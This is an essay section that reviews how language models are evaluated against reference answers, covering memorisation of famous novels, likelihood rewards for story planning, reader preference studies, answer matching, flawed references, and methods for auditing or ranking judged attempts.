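Unlike the randomly typing monkey that Zhan and colleagues imagine, a language model can type out a famous speech from *Hamlet* on its first attempt, because its training data contain many copies of the play. The Survival Game would record zero failures, the best possible result. But like a schoolchild who recites the speech, the model has shown a good memory and no particular talent for writing plays.

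Zhan and colleagues say they use human literary works to assess whether a model can produce excellent ones, but none of the writing sets they list is literary. The sets consist of Wikipedia articles, code, patents, scientific and medical papers, forum questions and answers, legal texts, and web pages in nine languages, some of which may contain stories. Zhan and colleagues justify treating the human's next word as the correct one by pointing out that these models learn to mimic human writing. That is a good reason to measure how well a model mimics people, but it doesn't show that models write better when they mimic people more closely.

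### Counting attempts to measure memory

Researchers who study privacy and copyright also count attempts to a fixed text, but they treat a low count as a sign of memorisation. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, take a passage from a model's training data, give the model the first part, and compute the probability p that it writes the rest word for word. They then ask how many attempts, n, give a chance of at least q of producing the text once:

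1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ q.

The left side is the formula for pass@k, with the original passage as the only acceptable answer. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(1 − q)/ln(1 − p).

In one of their examples, the model Pythia 12B has a 16.2% chance of reproducing a particular 50-token passage. Four attempts are enough for an even chance of seeing it, 14 for a 90% chance and 27 for a 99% chance. On average, the model fails about 5.2 times (0.838/0.162) before its first success. An evaluator using that passage as a reference answer would report those 5.2 failures as a measure of intelligence.

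Hayes and colleagues also checked the calculated probabilities against real attempts. They had a smaller Pythia model write 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the formula. The count can therefore be calculated from a single pass through the text, but it is difficult to decide what it measures.

The Pythia example also shows that a token-by-token count reveals little about recitation. The model ranks the correct token first at 49 of the 50 positions and second at the 37th, so the count is one failure. But a program that always chose the top-ranked token would get the 37th token wrong on every run and never reproduce the passage.

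### Which books have models memorised?

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this method to 200 books and 14 models. They took the books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers have used to train models. Half were a random sample, and the rest included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

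Cooper and colleagues moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted the continuation as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of about 0.87 per token.

Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, with extreme exceptions. This table gives the share of two novels that three models could reproduce in 50-token pieces, at three levels of reliability. All three models had trained on Books3.

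| Book and model | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 1 65B | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
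| *Sandman Slim*, Pythia 12B | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

For over 40% of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B would need at most two attempts on average to write the next two or three sentences exactly as J. K. Rowling did. It had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. The most likely reason is that the internet contains many copies of *Harry Potter* and quotations from it. The difference has nothing to do with which novel is harder to write.

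The choice of book can change which model looks better. Llama 3.1 70B is far ahead of Pythia 12B, a much smaller and older model, with *Harry Potter* as the reference, but Pythia is slightly ahead at the 50% level with *Sandman Slim*.

Models of similar size also differ a lot in how much they memorise. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for Qwen2.5 72B and 4% for a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. This gap is not evidence that Llama is a better novelist. Newer Llama models had generally memorised more than older ones of about the same size, so a reference test on famous novels would have appeared to show steady literary progress.

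Giving the model more of the book to start from makes the problem worse. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of the novel before each passage, and nearly 80% when given 800. Zhan and colleagues' writing tests began with long stretches of human text, which would help the model recall the original if the tests used a published novel.

A model can memorise particular books almost completely even if its average rate of memorisation is low. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. It also wrote a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter* after Cooper and colleagues gave it just the first few words.

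### Commercial models

Commercial language models can also reproduce books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them on 13 books in August and September 2025. They measured the share of each book that a model reproduced in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the share was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most tests on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less.

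Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each of the four models, so they warn against ranking the models by these results. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, which doesn't show that it couldn't reproduce the rest. A count of attempts to a reference answer treats every refusal as a failure, so a developer that trained its model to respect copyright would lower the model's score for literary ability.

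GPT-4.1 reproduced no passage of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count. It continued the story in its own words, with the same characters and similar events. Where Martin wrote "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood", GPT-4.1 wrote "A shadow emerged from the trees". Ahmed and colleagues caution that a few such examples prove little. Still, a critic would learn more about whether GPT-4.1 can write from this passage than from a perfect copy of Martin's chapter, even though it would be a failure by a reference count.

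### Novels that no model has read

An evaluator can avoid most of this by choosing an unpublished novel, or one published after the model's training data ended. Both studies included such novels as a check. Ahmed and colleagues used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, published in July 2025, and none of the four commercial models got past the first step of reproducing it. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books from 2025. The only passages that met their threshold were copyright notices and popular quotations, which an evaluator could remove.

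However, later models may train on a novel that was new when it was first used as a test, and their scores would then rise even if their writing hadn't improved. To compare models released in different years, an evaluator would have to keep finding new novels, and some of the difference in scores would come from the change of novels.

The bigger problem is that there are many other good ways to continue a story. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books from 2025, including the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Excluding the copyright notice and quotations, the most predictable of about 62,000 50-token passages had a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁶. The model would need about 10 quadrillion attempts to reproduce that passage, and Cooper and colleagues compare such a success to "a monkey at the typewriter". A novel of 100,000 tokens divides into 2,000 passages of that length. If they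 were all as predictable as this one, the probability of the whole novel would be about 10⁻³²⁰⁰⁰.

These figures also show how badly the Scale-Invariance Assumption can fail for fiction. Suppose Llama writes an acceptable continuation half the time, whichever novel it is given. The ratio k is the average number of attempts it needs to reproduce the reference, divided by the average number it needs to write any acceptable answer. For a *Harry Potter* passage that Llama reproduces half the time, k is 1. The most predictable passage of the new novel is just as long, but Llama reproduces it with probability 10⁻¹⁶, so k is 0.5/10⁻¹⁶, or 5 quadrillion.

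### Rewarding a model for predicting the next chapter

The probability a model assigns to a new novel's text may still help compare plans for the same chapter. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used it as a reward in training. They collected 30 novels published in 2024 or later, so that their models were unlikely to have memorised them. For each chapter, a model receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the plot so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of what happens next. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A second model, which doesn't change during training, uses the plan to write the chapter.

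The reward depends on how much the plan helps the second model to predict the real chapter. Gurung and Lapata measure this as the percentage fall in perplexity:

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100.

A plan that lowers the chapter's perplexity by less than 0.05% gets no reward, and one that lowers it by 2% or more gets the full reward of 1, with two reward levels in between. For example, lowering the perplexity from 20 to 19.6 gets the full reward. For a chapter of 2,000 tokens, this change makes the real text about 10¹⁷ times more probable, but its probability is still below 10⁻²⁵⁸⁴. As with the other likelihood rewards, such low probabilities are not a problem because the training only compares plans for the same chapter.

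Gurung and Lapata then asked people who work in creative writing to compare chapters by different versions of a model with 7 billion parameters. From the answers, they estimated that readers would prefer the version trained with the reward 76.5% of the time over the original model, and 64.7% of the time over an untrained version that also reasoned and planned. With only 20 judgements for each comparison, the 64.7% could easily be due to chance, and the 76.5% is only just outside what chance would produce.

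Gurung and Lapata also trained a version to imitate the real chapters. This is the most direct way to make human text more probable, but it produced the worst stories. Readers would prefer it to the original model only 15% of the time, largely because it kept repeating itself. They think a much larger collection of books would help, since the model had overfitted to the few it had.

Comparing the generated chapters with the real ones would not have revealed these preferences. ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, was between 0.09 and 0.11 for all four versions. The improvement in perplexity tracked readers' choices somewhat better, with a real but weak rank correlation of 0.33 over 60 comparisons. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which uses the same task, describes the reward as a proxy, and this seems accurate.

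In early trials, readers almost always preferred the novelist's chapter to anything the models wrote, so making a model's chapter more like the novelist's was likely to improve it. That would no longer be true of a model that wrote better chapters than the novelist.

### Comparing a story with a human one

Older research on short stories had the same advantage. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,056 stories, with one by a person and one by each of ten AI systems for each of 96 prompts. Three people rated every story from 1 to 5 on relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. The human stories averaged 3.76, and the best system, a version of GPT-2, averaged 2.73.

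Chhun and colleagues compared readers' ratings of the AI stories with 72 automatic measures, many of which score a story by its similarity to the human one. For individual stories, most of the Kendall correlations were below 0.5, and many were below 0.3. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.5 means that the measure and the readers put 75% of pairs of stories in the same order, and 0.3 means 65%. Guessing would give 50%.

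The correlations were higher, mostly between 0.4 and 0.7, when Chhun and colleagues averaged each system's scores and ranked the systems. Similarity to a human story could therefore roughly indicate which of these systems wrote better. But all of them wrote much worse than people, and some could barely write a coherent story. Simple counts that ignored the human story also did well. A count of repeated phrases predicted coherence about as well as any comparison with the human story.

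One of their examples shows what can go wrong even with weak systems. The prompt describes an afterlife in which people must fight every animal they have killed, and the main character was an exterminator. These are the average ratings over all six criteria, with two of the similarity scores:

| Story | Average rating | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
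| First AI story | 2.17 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Second AI story | 3.17 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The three raters liked the second AI story slightly better than the human one, though with so few raters the difference means very little. The human story scores a perfect 1.00 on both similarity measures because it is the reference, so no other story can score higher, even if every reader prefers it. On both measures, the second AI story's score is much closer to the first AI story's than to the human story's.

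### When readers prefer the AI's version

AI prose has since become good enough for this limit to matter. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. Both had to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, following a description of what happens in a passage by that author. The 50 authors included Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

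The judges, 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers, compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from a prompt with sample passages. In the second, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage that the writers had to imitate. The table gives the chance that a judge chose the AI's excerpt. The figures for prompting alone are calculated from the published odds ratios.

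| Judges and question | Prompting alone | After training on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The excerpts by the specially trained models shared little wording with the authors' original passages. Their ROUGE-L scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.23, where 1 means identical text, and Chakrabarty and colleagues checked that none of them copied the training books word for word. If the original passages had been the reference answers, all 30 excerpts would have counted as failures, and the human writers' excerpts presumably would have too.

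The models beat writers who were imitating an author, but they might not have beaten the author. A 450-word excerpt also can't show whether a model can sustain a plot or develop a character over a whole novel. Still, the preference for AI prose in short passages doesn't seem unique to this experiment. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz by The New York Times in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

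The evidence also gives some support to the idea behind the reference method. Training on an author's books presumably made that author's unseen passages more probable, and readers liked the results much better. Learning to predict good prose can therefore help a model write it, though not reliably, since Gurung and Lapata's imitation training had the opposite effect. Developers can use this kind of training without requiring the model to reproduce any particular passage.

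But predictable prose isn't necessarily good. The trained writers disliked the prompted excerpts partly because of their clichés, and Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the novelist Vauhini Vara: "great plots aren't predictable". A reference count is lower for a formulaic passage than for an original one, so an evaluator could lower the count by choosing more formulaic books. Suppose a model gives each token of a formulaic romance a typical probability of 0.6 and each token of a more inventive novel 0.4. Reproducing 50 tokens of the novel would then take about 600 million times as many attempts as reproducing 50 tokens of the romance.

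If readers replace the reference, the result may depend on which readers are chosen. After the special training, the writers agreed fairly well about which excerpt was better written, with a kappa of 0.67 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The general readers' kappa was only 0.12. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) argues that such differences between readers help explain why evaluations of AI fiction conflict.

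They also affect the failure count. Suppose an attempt succeeds when a reader considers it better written than a human writer's excerpt, and each attempt has the chance of success given in the table. With prompting alone, a model would fail nearly three times on average before satisfying one of the trained writers, but only about 0.75 times before satisfying a general reader. Training the model on the author's works lowers these averages to about 0.7 for the trained writers and 0.4 for general readers. An evaluator who counts failures this way has to decide, before the test begins, whose taste defines an acceptable answer.

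## What can an evaluator do when full checking costs too much?

An evaluator who cannot read every attempt can have a second model compare each one with the reference by meaning, not exact wording. Experts can also check a random sample of the attempts, or only the most promising ones.

### Comparing answers by meaning

If the reference answer to a chemistry question is "carbon dioxide", an exact comparison marks "CO₂" wrong. In answer matching, a second model reads the question, the reference and the attempt, and decides whether the attempt means the same thing as the reference. When a question has only one right answer, this removes most of the gap between X and X*, because the wording no longer matters.

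*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares this with other ways of grading. On hard MATH questions, where a program can check the final answers, the paper measures each method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance.

| Way of grading | Scott's π |
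|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares the answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| A program picks the option that the tested model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |

The small Qwen model graded far better with the reference than a model about 400 times its size did without it. The measure in the last row, which is the closest to a reference likelihood, was almost unrelated to whether the tested model could solve the problem. Chandak and colleagues suggest this may be because the model had no chance to reason first.

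They also graded answers by hand on two sets of questions answered in words, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent models that were given the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Strong models that weren't given it made more mistakes, and over 80% of these were wrong answers marked correct.

Evaluating 17 models with answer matching cost no more than evaluating them with multiple choice, partly because models write longer responses when given options. The human work is in finding suitable questions. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of theirs because the questions were too vague without the answer options or had several right answers.

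For the same reason, they don't recommend the method for theorem proving. It can also be a poor choice when an answer is easier to check directly than to compare with a reference. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a program can look for the loop instead of comparing the network with the reference. They also didn't test whether a model could cheat by listing several answers to make a match more likely. An evaluator who counts failures would have to rule that out, since each list contains several attempts.

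### When the reference is wrong

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studies how reference answers affect judges. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, taking about an hour to write and verify each one. They then graded six models' answers. The researchers also added corrected questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark.

In one test, a judge model had to pick the correct one of two answers. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to Scott's π.

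| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without an expert's reference answer, GPT-4o judged answers poorly when it couldn't answer the question itself. This is a serious problem when testing the strongest models, because the most important questions are often too hard for the judge as well.

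A wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues edited the experts' answers to make them incorrect and gave them to five judges as references, on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The judges' agreement with the experts was 0.69 with the right reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong one. When the reference was an answer to an unrelated question, agreement was 0.50. With a wrong reference, the judges mainly marked correct answers as wrong, although in some cases a judge identified the mistake and overruled the reference.

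Wrong references are common enough to matter. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 MT-Bench reference answers written by GPT-4 and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 128 problems from GSM8K, a school arithmetic set, with 10,000 attempts at each. The model matched the reference answer at least once on every problem but one, and that problem's reference was wrong. In the Survival Game, that problem would be in the far tail of the distribution, which determines the model's level. An evaluator should therefore recheck the references for the problems with the longest runs of failures.

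Tests for code can have the same fault. Brown and colleagues ran programs known to be correct on the tests for 122 competition problems, and for 35 of the problems at least one program failed. In some cases, the problem allowed several correct outputs but the tests accepted only one.

Experts don't necessarily have to write the references, though. With GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct as references, agreement was 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for answers written by experts.

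### Auditing a random sample

Often an evaluator needs only a model's success rate. A judge model can grade all the attempts cheaply, and experts can grade a random few of them to measure the judge's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general way to combine the two. For a success rate, the estimate is

corrected rate = judge's pass rate on all attempts − (judge's pass rate in the audit − experts' pass rate in the audit).

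Suppose a judge passes 30% of 10,000 attempts. Experts audit 200 attempts and find 20 false passes and 4 false failures. The judge therefore passed 16 more of the 200 than the experts would have, or 8%, so the corrected pass rate is 30% − 8% = 22%.

To find the standard error, count each false pass as 1, each false failure as −1 and each correct verdict as 0. The average over the audit is 0.08 and the variance is 24/200 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The judge's verdicts on all the attempts have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the standard error is

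√(0.1136/200 + 0.21/10,000) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. If the evaluator ignored the judge and used only the experts' verdicts, the standard error would be √(0.22 × 0.78/200), or 2.9 points. Getting that down to 2.4 points would take about 290 expert verdicts, so the judge saves the experts about 90.

If all 10,000 attempts are at one problem, the corrected rate also gives the expected number of failures before a success. At 22%, that is about 3.5 failures, compared with 2.3 at the judge's rate. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from about 17% (4.8 failures) to 27% (2.7 failures).

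The experts have to audit a random sample of all the attempts. If they checked only the attempts the judge passed, they would reject a third of them and estimate a rate of 20%, which is too low because it leaves out the good attempts the judge failed.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no correction of this kind can more than halve the number of expert verdicts needed. The savings in its experiments were even smaller. The saving in the example is about 31%.

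*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a related approach that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the example, if the judge passed 60 of the 200 audited attempts, it passed 40 of the 44 acceptable ones (91%) and 20 of the 156 others (13%). For it to pass 30% overall, the success rate p must satisfy 0.91p + 0.13(1 − p) = 0.30, which again gives about 22%.

The evaluator needs a new audit for each model, because those error rates may not hold for the next one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that the standard tests in HumanEval passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stronger models presumably make subtler mistakes.

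Random audits don't work well when successes are rare. If one attempt in a thousand is acceptable, an audit of 200 attempts has about an 82% chance of containing no acceptable ones. If the judge passes about 5% of attempts, nearly all of them wrongly, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is 16 times the true rate of 0.1%.

### Checking the most promising attempts

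To find a rare success, it makes more sense to rank the attempts by a cheap score and have the experts start at the top. Suppose generating and scoring an attempt costs 1 unit and verifying it costs 10. Suppose also that one attempt in 100 is acceptable, and that the top-scoring tenth contains 80% of the acceptable ones. If the evaluator verifies every attempt, finding an acceptable one costs 11/0.01 = 1,100 units on average. If the evaluator verifies only the top tenth, each attempt costs an average of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units and has a 0.008 chance of being both verified and acceptable, so finding an acceptable one costs 2/0.008 = 250 units on average. On average, the model makes 125 attempts instead of 100, but the experts verify only 12.5 of them.

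In practice, the evaluator doesn't know in advance how rare successes are or how useful the score is. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) presents an algorithm, ADAP, for this situation. It starts with a small batch of attempts and verifies the ones with the highest scores. If none passes, it generates more attempts, ranks them together with the unverified ones, and again verifies from the top. The batches and the number of verifications grow until an attempt passes.

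ADAP requires higher-scoring attempts to be at least as likely to pass as lower-scoring ones. Under that condition, Dughmi and colleagues prove that its average cost is at most 154 times that of the best possible strategy for someone who knew all the probabilities in advance. That guarantee is very loose, so the experiments are more informative. They used 27 competition mathematics problems and 83 programming problems, with the same costs of 1 and 10, and compared ADAP with the lowest-cost fixed plan, chosen with hindsight, that solves every problem. A fixed plan uses the same number of attempts and verifications for each problem.

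| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Average verifications per problem, ADAP | 155 | 61 |
| Average verifications per problem, fixed plan | 416 | 332 |
| Cost of the fixed plan relative to ADAP | 2.5 times | 5.1 times |

These savings are large, but 155 verdicts per problem is manageable only because programs did the verifying. At the pace of First Proof's second round, thirty referees would need about four days to write 155 reports on one problem. Checking a research proof probably costs far more than ten times as much as generating one. If so, it would be better to generate more attempts and verify fewer.

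The result depends on how well the score identifies correct attempts. Iyengar tested a score that combines the verdicts of many models. Submitting the attempt with the highest score gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time on 500 MATH problems, but only about 43% of the time on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where a single call to a judge model did better.

Ranking also can't show that a model is unable to solve a problem. Dughmi and colleagues tested only problems that the model had solved at least once, and on any other problem ADAP would never stop. Ranking doesn't give an exact failure count either. If the first attempt to pass is the 40th that the model wrote, the model failed at most 39 times before succeeding, but one of the earlier unverified attempts may have been acceptable.

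### How false passes accumulate

Dughmi and colleagues assume that the final verifier is always right. If it sometimes passes a bad attempt, every further attempt is another chance for that to happen.

Suppose the judge passes a fraction t of acceptable attempts and a fraction f of the others. If p is again the chance that an attempt is acceptable, an attempt passes with probability v = tp + f(1 − p). Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with an acceptable answer after N attempts, if the evaluator picks at random among those that passed, is

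(tp/v) × (1 − (1 − v)^N).

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The other factor, tp/v, is the share of passes that are acceptable, and no number of attempts can raise it. The table extends the earlier example of a judge that errs 5% of the time on good and bad attempts alike:

| Chance that an attempt is acceptable | Expected failures before an acceptable attempt | Expected failures before the judge passes one | Share of passes that are acceptable |
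|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 6.1 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 16 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 19 | 2% |
| 0 | infinite | 19 | 0% |

A judge that wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable answers gives every attempt at least a 5% chance of passing, so it passes something after about 19 failures on average, however hard the problem is. The recorded failure counts would then have an exponential tail, and any model would reach the Survival Game's Autonomous Level, even one that never wrote an acceptable answer.

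More attempts don't change the share of passes that are false on a single problem, but they raise it across a set of problems, because the easy problems pass early and later passes come mostly from the hard ones. Suppose the same judge grades attempts at 100 problems, half with a success chance of 1 in 2 per attempt and half with 1 in 1,000. After one attempt at each, about 28 problems have a pass, and 14% of those passes are false. After up to 100 attempts at each, nearly all the problems have a pass, and about half of the passes are false.

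*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on code. Models kept writing programs for HumanEval problems until one passed the benchmark's standard tests, and a much larger set of tests then checked whether that program was correct. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if the compute for the attempts was free.

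Stroebl and colleagues also found that a passing program from a weaker model was more likely to be wrong. As a result, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many attempts they made. This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that the tests catch a larger share of a weaker model's mistakes, because a weaker model makes so many more of them.

Asking several judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar looked at about 11,000 wrong answers to MATH problems, each graded by eight model judges. On average, a judge accepted 51% of them. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six judges, but the actual share was a third.

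A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share. On MATH, replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine calls reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter, and the success rate with 64 attempts per question rose by 4.8 points.

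Iyengar recommends running a small pilot with known verdicts to find out which case applies before spending more on judges. The pilots typically used 32 attempts per problem, so 64 problems would require 2,048 verdicts. Collecting that many is easy with an answer key but impractical for research proofs.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends on the kind of answer the task needs and how often the model succeeds. Some of these methods work well together. For example, experts can audit a model that grades legal opinions by a rubric.

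| Situation | Method | What people check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check any answer, as with Lean proofs or code | Run the program on every attempt | The formal statement or the tests, once | The statement or tests may not capture the intended task |
| The question has one right answer but many possible wordings | Answer matching | Each reference, once | A wrong reference makes the judge fail correct answers |
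| Many different answers are good, as with prose proofs and legal opinions | A model grader with a rubric or a reference as a guide | The rubric or reference, and a sample of verdicts | False passes accumulate over many attempts |
| Successes are fairly common and the evaluator wants a success rate | A model grades everything and experts audit a random sample | A few hundred attempts | The estimate is useless for very rare successes |
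| Successes are rare and the evaluator wants to find one | Rank the attempts and verify from the top | The highest-ranked attempts | It can't show that a model is unable to solve a problem |
| The answer has only one accepted form, or the evaluator wants to measure memorisation | Count attempts to the reference answer | The reference, once | Every other good answer counts as a failure |
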